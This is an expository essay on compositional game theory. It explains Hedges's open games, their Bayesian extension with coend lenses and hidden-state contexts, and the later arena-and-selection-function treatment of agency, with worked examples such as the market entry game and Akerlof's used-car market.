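# Jules Hedges's open games extended to beliefs, agency and feedback

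## What an open game is and what the first version left out

Open games are a mathematical model of strategic interaction. Each game is a component with inputs and outputs, so someone studying a market can connect small games into a large one and compute the large game's equilibria from its parts. Jules Hedges, a mathematician and computer scientist who lectures at the University of Strathclyde in Glasgow, introduced open games. He also co-founded 20squares, a startup that does economic modelling for blockchain projects, according to *Compositional game theory*, the Foresight Institute's announcement of one of his talks.

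In his doctoral thesis, *Towards compositional game theory*, Hedges (2016) dates almost the whole theory to an intense two weeks in February 2015. He had working code before he had written the definitions in mathematical language, and he admitted that he still struggled to understand some of them intuitively. Later work usually cites the shorter account in *Compositional Game Theory* (2016, published in 2018), by Ghani, Hedges, Viktor Winschel and Philipp Zahn.

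Joe Bolt, Hedges and Zahn extended open games to include chance and private information in *Bayesian open games*, which they posted as a preprint in 2019. The journal *Compositionality* accepted it in 2021, and the final text is from 2023. Matteo Capucci, Neil Ghani, Jérémy Ledent and Fredrik Nordvall Forsberg added explicit players in *Translating Extensive Form Games to Open Games with Agency* (2021). Capucci alone wrote *Diegetic Representation of Feedback in Open Games* (2023, first posted in 2022), which moves the players' reasoning about payoffs inside the game. Hedges is an author of only the Bayesian paper. He is connected to the other two through conversations, for which their authors thank him, and through a framework he developed with Capucci, Bruno Gavranović and Eigil Fjeldgren Rischel in *Towards foundations of categorical cybernetics* (2021).

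### Games and equilibria

In economics, a game has players, moves that each player can make, and a payoff for each player that depends on what everybody does. A strategy is a plan that gives a move for every situation the player might observe, and a strategy profile lists one strategy for every player. A best response is a strategy that gives a player at least as high a payoff as any alternative, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which every player's strategy is a best response.

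In the prisoner's dilemma, the usual illustration, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 2 each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other does, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect.

The same example shows why games are hard to build out of parts. A single agent who controlled both moves and wanted the best joint result would cooperate twice, so two maximisers side by side are not equivalent to one. In general, the equilibria of a whole game are not made up from the equilibria of its pieces. Hedges gets round this by recording how each component would respond in every possible environment, rather than only its equilibria. Each component's description then already covers what happens when it meets another,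 because one of those environments contains the other component.

### Lenses

The wiring consists of lenses. A lens from (X, S) to (Y, R) is a pair of functions, f : X → Y running forwards and g : X × R → S running backwards. The idea comes from databases, where f reads one field of a record, and g takes the old record and an edited field and returns the updated record. In a game, the forward function turns what has happened so far into a move, and the backward function turns later payoffs into payoffs for whoever moved earlier.

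Lenses compose in sequence when their ends match. Suppose a second lens, from (Y, R) to (Z, Q), has parts f′ and g′. Forwards, the composite applies f and then f′. Backwards, it takes the original x and a value q from the far end and computes

g(x, g′(f(x), q)).

The second lens converts q into an element of R, and the first converts that into an element of S. The formula uses x twice, once to reconstruct the input of the second lens and once as an input to g. This is harmless for ordinary functions but not for random ones, so Bolt and colleagues had to move to coend lenses, whose two maps share a hidden memory. Parallel composition is simpler. It places two lenses side by side, and each handles its own half of a pair of inputs and a pair of payoffs.

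### The deterministic open game

An open game from (X, S) to (Y, R) has

- a set Ω of strategy profiles;
- for each profile σ in Ω, a lens from (X, S) to (Y, R), whose forward map is the play function and whose backward map is the coplay function;
- for each context, a best-response relation on Ω, which relates σ to σ′ when every player in the game would be content with their own part of σ′ if all the others kept to σ.

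X contains observations, Y contains moves, R contains utilities and S contains coutilities. A context closes the game off so it can be analysed. Here it is a pair (x, k), where the state x in X records what happened beforehand and the function k : Y → R gives the payoff of each move. An equilibrium in that context is a profile that the relation pairs with itself.

The smallest interesting open game is one decision by one person. Its strategies are all the functions from X to Y, its utilities are real numbers, and it passes nothing back, so S has a single element. In the context (x, k), a strategy σ′ is a best response when the move σ′(x) maximises k. The old strategy σ doesn't affect which strategies are best responses, because there is nobody else to respond to. The condition constrains σ′ only at the observation x that occurs, so σ′ can prescribe any move after other observations.

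Coutility is the payoff information that a game passes back to whatever came before it. Hedges called the coplay function, which produces it, probably the most mysterious part of the definition. Ghani and colleagues give the example of buying champagne through a friend. You give money to a friend who knows about champagne and ask for a bottle. Your satisfaction depends on the bottle, which depends on what your friend does with the money and on what the shops have. The bottle your friend hands over is the coutility of your friend's game, and it becomes the utility of yours.

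The thesis gives a more mathematical example, in which one player repeatedly makes the same kind of decision and discounts the future by a factor β between 0 and 1. Each stage receives a number r from the next stage, which is the value of everything still to come. The player chooses the move that maximises the current payoff plus βr, and the stage passes this sum back to the previous stage.

### How a composite finds its equilibria

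When a game G is followed by a game H, H observes G's moves, and H's coutilities are G's utilities. A profile for the composite is a pair (σ, τ), with σ for G and τ for H. To decide whether (σ′, τ′) is a best response to (σ, τ) in a context (x, k), we test each part separately, in a local context that already includes the other part's strategy.

For H the payoff function k stays as it was, and the state becomes the move that G makes when it plays σ at x. For G the state x stays as it was, and the payoff function becomes

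k₁(y) = coplay of H under τ, at state y and payoff k(play of H under τ, at y).

To find G's local payoff from a move y, we let H reply according to τ, look up the resulting payoff, and use H's coplay function to pass the relevant share back to G. Both local contexts come from composing lenses, with σ attached on the left for H's context and τ on the right for G's. For games in parallel, we find each game's local context by fixing the other's move. If B defects in the prisoner's dilemma, A's local payoff function sends "cooperate" to 0 and "defect" to 1, so A faces a one-person choice.

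So the modeller never has to supply a payoff function for the earlier game by hand. *A Category Theoretic Approach to Approximate Game Theory* (2025) gives this as the advantage of open games over simpler ways of composing decisions in sequence, which take the first game's utility function as given. Ghani and colleagues also state theorems that composites of decisions have exactly the classical best responses, both for simultaneous games and for sequential games in which everyone sees all earlier moves.

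### The entry game

Firm A is deciding whether to enter a market that firm B already occupies. If A stays out, A gets 0 and B gets 2. If A enters, B either accommodates, which gives each firm 1, or fights a price war, which gives each firm −1.

There is a small obstacle. In the sequential games just mentioned, the moves available at each stage cannot depend on earlier moves, and Hedges notes that this restriction excludes the market entry game in its usual form, where B has nothing to do if A stays out. The remedy is to let B make a move regardless and have the payoff function ignore it. With A's move written first and A's payoff first, the payoff function is

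k(out, accommodate) = k(out, fight) = (0, 2), k(in, accommodate) = (1, 1), k(in, fight) = (−1, −1).

In A's component, A chooses a move without observing anything. B's component takes A's move as its state, adds B's reply, and sends both moves to k, which returns two payoffs. B maximises the second, and the coplay function passes the first back to A as coutility.

In the profile "stay out, fight if entered", we get A's local context by holding B's plan fixed. If A stays out, k₁(out) = 0, whatever idle move B makes. If A enters, B fights, so k₁(in) = −1. Staying out maximises k₁, so A passes the equilibrium check.

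B's local context comes from holding A's strategy fixed. A stays out, so B's state is "out", and B's local payoff function k₂ gives k₂(accommodate) = k₂(fight) = 2. Both moves maximize k₂, so B's strategy is also optimal in its context, whatever B plans to do if A enters. The profile is therefore an equilibrium.

The same two calculations settle the other profiles. B's idle move after "out" makes no difference, so the table leaves it out.

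| A's move | B's plan if A enters | A's local payoffs (out, in) | B observes | B's local payoffs (accommodate, fight) | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| out | fight | 0, −1 | out | 2, 2 | yes |
| in | accommodate | 0, 1 | in | 1, −1 | yes |
| out | accommodate | 0, 1 | out | 2, 2 | no: A would rather enter |
| in | fight | 0, −1 | in | 1, −1 | no: both would change |

The equilibrium in the top row rests on an empty threat. If A entered, B would get 1 by not fighting and −1 by fighting, so it would have no reason to fight. But A stays out, so B observes "out", and the test never evaluates B's plan to fight if A enters. Nash's definition has the same gap, and open games reproduce it because their fixed points are what Bolt and colleagues call "plain old Nash equilibria".

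Game theorists usually rule out empty threats by requiring subgame perfection, which means that the strategies must remain an equilibrium from every point of the game onwards, including points that play never reaches. Only "enter, accommodate" meets this requirement. Hedges tried to build it in with a second rule for sequential composition, under which H has to pass its test in every state that some strategy of G could produce. In the entry game, B would then face a test after "in" as well, and fighting would fail it. But a diagram of two sequential games side by side can be read either as two sequences running in parallel or as two simultaneous rounds, one after the other, and under the second rule these readings can have different best responses. Hedges concluded in the thesis that the definition was wrong. The basic theory kept Nash equilibrium, and subgame perfection requires an additional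 operator.

### What was missing

Empty threats aside, the 2018 theory was too narrow for most situations that economists care about. Neither nature nor the players could make random moves, so a game like matching pennies had no equilibrium. In that game, one player wants two coins to match and the other wants them to differ, so whoever is losing would always rather switch. The thesis had already treated randomised strategies in simultaneous games, but it left open how a player should update beliefs after an observation. Ghani and colleagues described the general extension to random strategies as "possible but surprisingly difficult".

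Players also could not hold private information. Everyone knew the payoffs and the structure of the game. The first version therefore could not model a used-car dealer who knows the state of the car better than the buyer does, or a bidder who cannot tell how many rivals are in the auction.

The definition also has no players. It includes strategies and decisions but doesn't record whose they are, and two decisions in a diagram are tested separately even if the modeller meant them as moves by one person. One symptom appears in how Ghani and colleagues define equality between open games. To make composition associative, they treat games as equal when their strategies and best responses correspond, so the prisoner's dilemma equals a one-person choice among four options with a single best one. They attribute this to their choice of equivalence, and a finer construction does avoid it. But Capucci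 and colleagues consider the missing notion of player a weakness because it makes open games harder to relate to the rest of game theory.

Finally, the lenses leave out the players' reasoning. A lens carries moves forwards and payoffs backwards, but it doesn't make the comparison that defines a player, between what a move earned and what another would have earned. That comparison happens in the best-response relation, which the modeller attaches to the lenses separately. Capucci set out to remove this relation and recover the comparison from the flow of information in the game.

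## Bayesian open games and how they represent chance, private information and beliefs

A bidder in a sealed auction knows what the item is worth to her, but usually not what it is worth to her rivals. Payoffs are part of a game's definition, so strictly speaking she doesn't know which game she is playing. Bolt and colleagues use the approach economists have used since the late 1960s, when John Harsanyi replaced the unknown game with a known game that begins with a random draw. The published version of their paper applies this approach to an auction, a used-car market and a class of game trees, none of which appeared in the 2019 preprint.

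### Harsanyi's types

In Harsanyi's construction, each player i has a set Tᵢ of types. A type contains the player's private information, such as her valuation of the item. Chance draws a type for every player from a joint distribution π, the common prior, and each player sees only her own. Payoffs can depend on everyone's types and moves. As in poker, each player knows the whole game, including the odds of each draw, but not the types drawn for the other players.

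A strategy gives each type a probability distribution over moves, so it is a function Tᵢ → D(Yᵢ), where D(Yᵢ) is the set of distributions that put positive probability on finitely many elements of Yᵢ. Once a player sees her type, she uses Bayes' rule to update π and get probabilities for the other players' types. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, no player of any type could raise her expected payoff under these updated probabilities by changing her move.

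To express this, open games need random moves and a way to record what a player doesn't know. In *Probability and nondeterminism in compositional game theory*, the thesis behind the paper, Bolt (2019) recalls that adding these at first seemed to need only a slight change to the definitions. He took about six months to reach a first version that worked.

### Why random lenses fail to compose

The natural first step is to make both maps of a lens random, giving X → D(Y) and X × R → D(S). A composite lens then draws the move y twice, because its backward half recomputes y from x using the random forward map.

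Suppose lens 1 tosses a fair coin and sends the result forwards to lens 2, which sends it unchanged to lens 3. In the backward pass, lenses 2 and 3 both use the result. If we join lenses 2 and 3 first, the backward pass tosses the coin once and gives both lenses the same result. If we join lenses 1 and 2 first, it tosses the coin once for lens 2 and again for lens 3, and the results agree only half the time. So composition is not associative.

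The repair comes from Mitchell Riley's *Categories of Optics* (2018). A coend lens from (X, S) to (Y, R) consists of a set A and two random maps,

X → D(A × Y) and A × R → D(S).

The forward map draws a move y together with an element a of A, the lens's internal memory, and the backward map reads a instead of drawing again. When two coend lenses compose, the composite has memory A × A′, and no map runs twice. In the coin example, lenses 2 and 3 each store a copy of the single toss, so the result no longer depends on the bracketing.

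Many choices of the memory A describe the same behaviour. A lens might store a number and square it in the backward map, or square it in the forward map and store the square. Two descriptions count as the same lens if we can turn one into the other by moving such steps between the forward and backward maps. A coend is the construction that collects all descriptions and imposes this equivalence. With deterministic maps, the lens can store x, and coend lenses reduce to ordinary ones. *Optics for Premonoidal Categories* (2023) later placed Riley's lenses with side effects, such as random draws, in a more general theory where the order of two parallel operations can matter.

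### Why a context needs hidden states

The definition of a context also had to change. The obvious random version of the deterministic context (x, k) is a distribution on X together with a random payoff map Y → D(R). Bolt and colleagues use diagrams to show that this version breaks the parallel composition of three games, and a shared coin illustrates the problem.

Players 2 and 3 both see one toss of a fair coin and copy it, so they always make the same move. Player 1 sees nothing and chooses between a sure payoff of 0.75 and a bet that pays 1 if players 2 and 3 match. Player 1 should bet, because the bet always pays 1.

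To test player 1's strategy, we fix the strategies of the other two. If we group players 2 and 3 together, we draw their observations jointly, so they match with probability 1 and betting is the best response. If we group players 1 and 2 together, we first eliminate player 3 by averaging over what player 3 might see, and then eliminate player 2 in the same way. Each average uses the coin's distribution separately, as though there were two coins. The probability of a match drops to 1/2, so the sure payoff looks better, even though we have changed only the grouping.

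The corrected context has three parts:

- a set Θ of hidden states;
- a joint distribution p on Θ × X;
- a payoff map k : Θ × Y → D(R).

Θ contains whatever the player doesn't observe but might affect her payoff, and p is a joint probability distribution over hidden states and observations. Contexts are subject to the same kind of equivalence as coend lenses. In the example, Θ contains the pair of observations made by players 2 and 3, and p gives probability 1/2 to (heads, heads) and 1/2 to (tails, tails). Both groupings now use this distribution, so player 1 is certain of a match under either one. Composition works much as before, except that information we would have averaged away goes into Θ.

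Bolt found this form of the definition. Guillaume Boisseau then suggested a more abstract one, in which a context is a lens built out of lenses. The two are equivalent for probability, and the abstract form shortens the proofs.

### The Bayesian agent

The basic decision-maker is now a Bayesian agent, whose strategies are all the functions σ : X → D(Y). In a context (Θ, p, k), the agent takes p as a prior. After observing x, it updates to

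p(θ | x) = p(θ, x) / Σ p(θ′, x),

where the sum runs over all hidden states θ′. The strategy σ is a best response if, for every x that has positive probability, σ(x) maximises the expected payoff under p(θ | x).

Bolt and colleagues work through an example with biased coins. An agent has a coin that lands on one side 75% of the time and is equally likely to favour heads or tails. She tosses it and sees the result. Somebody else secretly tosses a second coin with the same bias, and she gets 1 if she correctly guesses how it landed and 0 if she doesn't.

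Here the observation is the first toss and the hidden state is the second. Both coins show heads with probability

½ · (¾)² + ½ · (¼)² = 5/16.

Two tails also have probability 5/16, and each of the two mixed results has probability 3/16. So if she sees heads, the probability that the secret coin also shows heads is (5/16) / (5/16 + 3/16) = 5/8. Guessing heads then earns 5/8 on average, and guessing tails earns 3/8. The same reasoning applies if she sees tails, so her only best response is to repeat what she saw.

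We could also take the bias as the hidden state and let the payoff map toss the second coin after the guess. Seeing heads raises the probability of a bias towards heads from ½ to ¾, and the second coin then shows heads with probability ¾ · ¾ + ¼ · ¼, which is again 5/8. The two descriptions differ only in when the second toss happens, so they are equivalent contexts. Bolt and colleagues prove that an agent's best responses are always the same in equivalent contexts.

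### Auctions and shared signals

In the auction example, two bidders submit sealed bids. The higher bidder wins and pays her bid, so her payoff is her valuation minus that bid, and the loser gets 0. A fair coin decides ties. The two valuations are drawn from the prior π, and each is passed to its bidder and to the payoff function. If the valuations are correlated, a bidder learns something about her rival's valuation from her own. Correlation is likely for a construction contract, since similar costs affect both firms. If each valuation is high or low with equal probability and the two agree 80% of the time, a bidder with a high valuation assigns probability 0.8 to her rival's valuation also being high.

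Proposition 4.6.5 shows that any Bayesian game in Harsanyi's sense can be represented as an open game with the same best-response relation, whose fixed points are therefore the Bayesian Nash equilibria. The open game has one Bayesian agent for each player, and the agents are placed in parallel between the prior and the payoff function.

The definition of equilibrium that the paper takes from game theory requires every type to play optimally, but the agents only have to do so for types with positive probability. This small mismatch disappears when the prior gives every type positive probability. For a type with probability zero, Bayes' rule divides zero by zero, so the stricter condition has no clear meaning without a further convention.

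Bayesian open games also cover players who coordinate through a shared signal. Bolt gives the example of two people who want to meet but can't remember which of two restaurants they agreed on. Their payoffs are 3 and 2 if they meet at the first restaurant, 2 and 3 if they meet at the second, and zero if they miss each other. In one equilibrium, each independently goes to their own favourite with probability 3/5, so they meet 48% of the time and each has an expected payoff of 1.2. If they both see a fair coin flip and use it to pick the restaurant, they always meet, each has an expected payoff of 2.5, and neither gains by ignoring the coin. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium.

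*Compositional Game Theory with Mixed Strategies* (Ghani, Kupke and colleagues, 2020) added randomness in a simpler way. The play and coplay functions stay deterministic, so ordinary lenses are enough, and probabilities over strategies appear only in the equilibrium condition. This approach can model matching pennies. If the other player shows heads with probability q, the player who wants a match expects 2q − 1 from heads and 1 − 2q from tails, and is willing to randomise only when q = 1/2. The other player's calculation is symmetric, so in equilibrium both show heads with probability 1/2.

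Ghani, Kupke and colleagues' definition of simultaneous play requires the players in an equilibrium to randomise independently, and the proof of associativity relies on this. They left correlated equilibria as an open problem. Their contexts also have no hidden states, so players have nothing to update their beliefs about.

### The used-car market

The paper illustrates beliefs in sequential play with a small version of George Akerlof's market for "lemons", or bad used cars. Chance draws the quality of a car. The seller sees the quality and names a price. The buyer observes only the price and accepts or rejects it, so the hidden state includes the quality. The distribution p comes from running the seller's strategy, so what the buyer should believe after each price depends on how the seller sets prices.

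Suppose half the cars are good. A good car is worth 8 to the seller and 10 to the buyer, and a bad one is worth 2 to the seller and 4 to the buyer, so every car ought to be sold. The seller can ask 3 or 9.

In one equilibrium, the seller always asks 9 for a good car. For a bad car, the seller asks 9 a fifth of the time and 3 otherwise. The buyer always accepts 3 but accepts 9 only one time in seven. A car priced at 9 is then good with probability 5/6, which makes it worth exactly 9 on average, so the buyer is indifferent between accepting and refusing. A seller with a bad car is also indifferent, because asking 3 gives a certain profit of 1 and asking 9 gives a one-in-seven chance of a profit of 7. Six out of seven good cars stay unsold, even though the buyer values them more than the seller does. This illustrates Akerlof's point that private information can prevent trades that would benefit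 both sides.

### Beliefs after unexpected moves

With the same numbers there is another equilibrium, in which nobody sells a car. The seller asks 9 for every car and the buyer rejects both prices. Rejecting 9 makes sense because the average car is worth only 7. The seller never asks 3, so equilibrium does not constrain the buyer's reply to that price. But the buyer's threat to reject 3 is empty, like the threat in the entry game. Even a bad car is worth 4 to the buyer, so rejecting 3 would be a mistake whatever the buyer believed about the quality.

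Subgame perfection would not rule this out, because a subgame has to start where the person moving knows everything that has happened, and the buyer doesn't know the quality. Game theorists therefore use stronger solution concepts, which specify beliefs as well as strategies. In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, every player has a belief after every possible observation, including unexpected ones, and plays optimally given that belief. The beliefs must follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies. The buyer would then have to accept 3, and a seller with a bad car would ask for it.

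Sequential equilibrium also requires the beliefs to be limits of those that Bayes' rule would give if every player occasionally made every move by mistake. Every finite game tree with perfect recall, meaning that players never forget what they knew or did, has a sequential equilibrium. *A Characterization of Sequential Equilibrium through ε-Perfect γ-Sequential Equilibrium* (2025) includes a proof.

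Bolt and colleagues leave open whether compositional game theory can accommodate these concepts. The later paper *A Category Theoretic Approach to Approximate Game Theory* extends open games to a different problem, approximate equilibria.

### How much a different agent could change

Bolt and colleagues point out that their lenses, contexts and rules of composition refer to neither maximisation nor Bayes' rule, which appear only in the definition of an agent. A modeller could therefore substitute agents who overreact to evidence or settle for a good enough option, and compose them in the same way. Behavioural economists study such agents, but Bolt and colleagues said that nobody had yet explored this use of the framework.

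A substitute agent still has to behave identically in equivalent contexts. This rules out, for example, an agent who treats all hidden states as equally likely, because splitting one hidden state into two identical copies gives an equivalent context but changes the agent's probabilities.

The same restriction means that a new agent alone can't repair the no-trade equilibrium. In the paper's diagram of the car market, one copy of the price goes to the buyer and another goes straight to the payoff function, so the second copy belongs to the buyer's hidden state. Contexts are equivalent if they differ only at hidden states of probability zero. When the seller never asks 3, the buyer's context contains no information about the payoff from accepting 3, so no decision rule can take that payoff into account. A repair would also have to change the wiring or the definition of a context.

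Bolt's thesis lists other games that the framework doesn't cover. It can't represent explicit hierarchies of belief, in which one player has beliefs about another's beliefs about the first, and so on. It also can't represent players whose priors differ or are wrong. Bolt attributes the difficulty with different priors to the way games compose. An agent can't easily have its own prior over Θ, because equivalent contexts can have entirely different sets of hidden states.

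### Balanced game trees

Economists usually draw a game that unfolds over time as a tree. Each node is a situation, each branch is a move, and the payoffs are at the leaves. An information set groups nodes that the person moving can't tell apart. Theorem 4.7.4 translates such a tree into a Bayesian open game on four conditions:

- every path from the root to a leaf has the same length;
- each information set lies within one level of the tree;
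- a single player owns all the information sets on a level, and chance moves at the root;
- every node on a level has the same available moves.

Each level of the tree becomes a component in which a Bayesian agent observes the information set and chooses a move, and a function then computes the next node. When we compose the levels in sequence, the strategy profiles are the same as those of the tree, with random choices allowed at each information set. According to the theorem, the best responses are also the same.

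A modeller can force other trees into this shape by adding dummy nodes, and moves with payoffs so bad that nobody would choose them. Bolt and colleagues call this "obviously" unsatisfactory. They offer the theorem as an argument that Bayesian open games are as expressive as game trees, not as a practical translation. A practical translation would need an operator for choosing between games, and nobody yet understood that operator well in the Bayesian setting.

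Streufert (2020), in *The Category of Node-and-Choice Extensive-Form Games*, handles trees much more generally, with infinite horizons and arbitrary information sets. But the purpose of Streufert's category is to define precisely when two differently written trees are the same game. Its objects are whole games, and the maps between them transform nodes, choices, players and utilities. Streufert proves, for instance, that equivalent games in this sense have corresponding Nash equilibria in strategies without randomisation. The category has no way to wire fragments of games together, which Streufert considers the larger contribution of Bolt and colleagues. Streufert was comparing the category with their preprint, and the tree theorem has since narrowed the gap in generality, but only for finite trees, and directly only for balanced ones.

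The lack of a notion of a player also causes a problem for the theorem. Its conditions let one player own several levels, but sequential composition tests each level separately. For example, suppose a single player first chooses whether to stay or go, and then chooses left or right. Staying gives a payoff of 1 whatever comes next. Going gives a payoff of 10 if the player then chooses right, and 0 if left.

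The plan "stay, and choose left in any case" is an equilibrium of the open game because the player cannot gain by changing either decision alone. Going would lead to left and a payoff of 0, and after staying both moves give 1. However, the player could get 10 by changing both decisions together. In an ordinary game tree, a best response can change a player's moves on several levels at once, so the theorem can be relied on only when each player moves on a single level.

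## Agency and the translation of game trees into open games

In the stay-or-go example, testing each decision separately would be right if two people made them, but it is too weak when one person makes both. The original definition of an open game has no way to record which case the modeller means.

In *Games with players*, a talk from the month before the paper on agency appeared, Capucci (2021) traces the problem to a difference between the rules of a game and the people playing it. A modeller can describe the rules one component at a time, because the rules only govern how information flows. But a player may observe and act at several distant points, so no single component contains the whole player. The equilibria of the earlier theory therefore only rule out profitable "one-shot deviations", in which a player changes one decision, while a Nash equilibrium must also rule out gains from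 changing several decisions at once.

### Arenas and selection functions

Capucci and colleagues split a game into an arena, which contains the rules, and a selection function, which contains the preferences. An arena is a parametrised lens, meaning a lens with an extra boundary where strategies enter and rewards leave. For an arena from (X, S) to (Y, R) with strategy profiles Ω and rewards ℧, the two maps are

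play : Ω × X → Y and coplay : Ω × X × R → ℧ × S.

The coplay function now has two outputs. The coutility in S goes back to earlier games, as before, and the reward in ℧ goes to the players. The original definition left rewards implicit.

In a context (x, k), the arena reduces to a function u : Ω → ℧, which gives the reward from each profile. To compute u(ω), we play ω at x, apply k to the resulting move, and read the reward from the coplay function. A selection function is a rule

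ε : (Ω → ℧) → 𝒫(Ω)

that takes any such valuation and returns the set of acceptable profiles. The standard example is argmax, which returns the profiles with the highest value. An open game with agency is an arena together with a selection function, and its equilibria in the context (x, k) are the elements of ε(u).

If the game has several players, each player p has a strategy set Ωₚ, a reward set ℧ₚ and a selection function εₚ. The Nash product combines the selection functions into one for the whole game. For two players with selection functions ε and η, and a valuation u = (u₁, u₂), it is

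(ε ⊠ η)(u) = {(ω₁, ω₂) : ω₁ ∈ ε(u₁(−, ω₂)) and ω₂ ∈ η(u₂(ω₁, −))}.

The dash marks the strategy that varies, so the first player evaluates each of their own strategies against a fixed ω₂, and the second player evaluates each of theirs against a fixed ω₁.

Theorem 1 concerns games in which all players move once, simultaneously, and a table gives the payoffs. The arena for such a game passes the moves out and the payoffs back unchanged. If every player uses argmax, the equilibria of the open game are exactly the Nash equilibria of the original game.

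### One person making two decisions

Suppose a game has two decisions, each between L and R, and both decision-makers receive the same payoff. The payoff is 1 after (L, L), 2 after (R, R), and 0 after a mismatch.

With two players, we use the Nash product of two argmaxes. If the second player chooses L, the first gets 1 by choosing L and 0 by choosing R, so L is acceptable. The second player's calculation is the same, so (L, L) is an equilibrium. (R, R) is also an equilibrium, and both players would prefer it, but neither can reach it from (L, L) by changing only their own choice.

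Now suppose one person makes both decisions. We regroup the arena, so that a strategy for this person is a pair of moves. Regrouping also delivers two rewards to the same person, and argmax needs a single number. The rewards are equal, so we keep one copy and discard the other. The valuation is then

u(L, L) = 1, u(R, R) = 2, u(L, R) = u(R, L) = 0,

and argmax returns only (R, R). The rules and payoffs have not changed, only the ownership of the decisions.

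Regrouping is a special case of reparametrisation, which attaches a lens to the boundary for strategies and rewards. The lens goes from a new pair (Ω′, ℧′) to the old pair (Ω, ℧). Its forward map turns new strategies into old ones, and its backward map turns old rewards into new ones. To regroup, the modeller gives a function from the old set of players to the new one, and the lens only rearranges the strategies and rewards to match. For example, if two arenas with the same two players are composed in sequence, the composite has four players, and regrouping reduces them to two.

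The backward map often involves a judgement about what the player cares about. In the framework paper, Capucci, Hedges and colleagues give both decisions in the prisoner's dilemma to one person who maximises the sum of the payoffs. With the payoffs used earlier, the sum is 4 if the person cooperates twice, 3 if they cooperate once, and 2 if they never cooperate, so the only solution is to cooperate twice. If the backward map kept just the first prisoner's payoff, the same person would defect in the first decision and cooperate in the second, for a payoff of 3.

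Other reparametrisations model coalitions that share their profits, or a player who must use the same strategy in every round of a repeated game. The second kind copies one strategy into several places. In a conference talk on the paper, Capucci and colleagues pointed out that composition and choice between arenas cannot produce this copying, which they summed up as "agency is non-local".

### Agency as a feature of the model

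In the framework paper, an agent is whatever controls a system through its parameters. The agent acts through one side of the extra boundary and receives feedback through the other. Games fit this description, with strategies as parameters. Neural networks do too, with weights as parameters and an algorithm such as gradient descent as the agent.

Capucci and colleagues add in a footnote that agency is a property of the model of a system, not of the system itself. An arena is an ordinary lens from (Ω × X, ℧ × S) to (Y, R) in which the modeller has set Ω and ℧ apart as belonging to someone. For example, a modeller could treat a thermostat's setting as part of the initial state, or as a strategy whose reward is a comfortable room. The heating works the same way under both descriptions, but only the second has an agent. This definition doesn't require the agent to have beliefs or intentions.

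The framework also separates a decision from the goal behind it. A decision consists of a choice and a payoff, and the selection function describes what the player wants from that payoff. An arena and a selection function together determine an open game of the original kind, but the open game does not determine them. Capucci later credited Gavranović with pointing out "conceptual flaws" in how open games with agency used selection functions.

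### Choosing between arenas

In a game tree, a move can affect which moves are available next and who makes them, so the arena that follows has to depend on what has happened. To allow this, Capucci and colleagues define two operators that combine a family of arenas Aᵢ into one.

In external choice, the environment picks the arena. The incoming state contains a label i and a state for Aᵢ. The players don't control the label, so they need a strategy for every arena in the family, but they receive a reward only from the one they play.

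In internal choice, the players choose the arena. The environment supplies a state for every arena, and a strategy consists of a label i and a strategy for Aᵢ alone. If there are several players, the operator doesn't specify who makes the choice, so the modeller does this by reparametrisation. In one of the paper's examples, each player submits a vote along with a strategy for every arena. If no arena wins a majority, they play a default arena, which might penalise everyone.

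With external choice, firm B no longer has to make an idle move in the entry game when firm A stays out. We can follow A's decision with an external choice between B's decision and a stopped arena, in which nobody does anything. B's only strategies are to accommodate or fight A's entry. The equilibria are the same as before, including the one that rests on B's empty threat.

Both operators require all the arenas to have the same set of utilities R. To relax this, Capucci and colleagues would need a version of lenses in which the type of payoff can depend on the move.

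### From a tree to an open game

The paper defines a tree recursively as either a leaf, which gives a payoff to every player, or a node, which has an owner, a finite number of moves, and a smaller tree for each move. A player's strategy specifies a move at every node the player owns, even at nodes that the player's earlier moves rule out.

The translation follows the same recursion:

1. A leaf becomes an arena with no decisions, which passes payoffs back unchanged.
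2. A node becomes a single decision, followed by an external choice among the translated subtrees. The move made at the node is the label that picks the subtree.
3. Regrouping joins the decision at the node to any decisions that its owner makes further down. The node and the subtrees return copies of the same payoffs, so the translation discards one copy and gives each player their own payoff from the other.
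4. If the tree has information sets, a reparametrisation copies one move to every node in each set.
5. Each player receives an argmax selection function over their complete strategies, and the Nash product combines these functions.

The result has a single initial state, and its moves are the complete paths through the tree. The modeller completes the game by supplying the function that gives the payoffs at the end of each path.

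Theorem 2 covers trees with perfect information, in which players always know where they are in the tree. It shows that the equilibria of the translated game are exactly the Nash equilibria of the tree. Hedges had proved a result of this kind in eight pages in his thesis, and the recursive definitions make the new proof much shorter. Theorem 3 extends the result to trees with information sets. Neither theorem requires the equal path lengths and other restrictions in Bolt and colleagues' theorem for balanced trees, and a player can own nodes on any number of levels.

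The translation therefore handles the stay-or-go example correctly. Its one player has four strategies, and argmax compares them all together, so it selects only "go, then right". If two people with identical payoffs each made one of the decisions, "stay, and choose left in any case" would still be an equilibrium. Capucci and colleagues make the same point with a larger tree, in which two players always receive the same payoff but cannot coordinate a change because they are different people.

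### An example with a hidden move

In the paper's Example 2, player 1 chooses L or R, and then player 2 chooses ℓ or r. The payoffs, with player 1's first, are:

| | ℓ | r |
|---|---|---|
| L | 1, 4 | 0, 0 |
| R | 5, 2 | 0, 2 |

Suppose first that player 2 sees player 1's move. Player 2 must plan two replies, one to L and one to R. One equilibrium is for player 1 to choose L and player 2 to answer L with ℓ and R with r. Player 1 gets 1 and would get 0 by switching to R. Player 2 gets 4, the highest payoff available, and the planned reply to R doesn't affect player 2's payoff because player 1 doesn't choose R.

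Now suppose player 2 doesn't see the move. The nodes after L and R belong to one information set, so player 2 has to make the same move at both. The translation first gives player 2 a separate reply at each node. It then attaches a lens whose forward map sends ℓ to (ℓ, ℓ) and r to (r, r), which leaves player 2 with two strategies instead of four.

Player 2 can no longer answer L and R differently, and the equilibrium just described disappears. If player 2 chooses ℓ, player 1 gets 5 from R and 1 from L, so (R, ℓ) is an equilibrium with payoffs of 5 and 2. (R, r) also meets Capucci and colleagues' definition of an equilibrium, although they call (R, ℓ) the only one. Player 1 gets 0 from either move against r, and player 2 gets 2 from either move against R, so neither can gain by switching.

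### Limits of the translation

Theorems 2 and 3 cover finite trees without chance moves and strategies without randomisation. Matching pennies, written as a tree with a hidden move, still has no equilibrium after translation. Bolt and colleagues' theorem allows chance and random moves, but only for balanced trees. Capucci and colleagues say the framework's method of turning arenas into open games also works for Bayesian open games, but the tree theorems do not cover that case.

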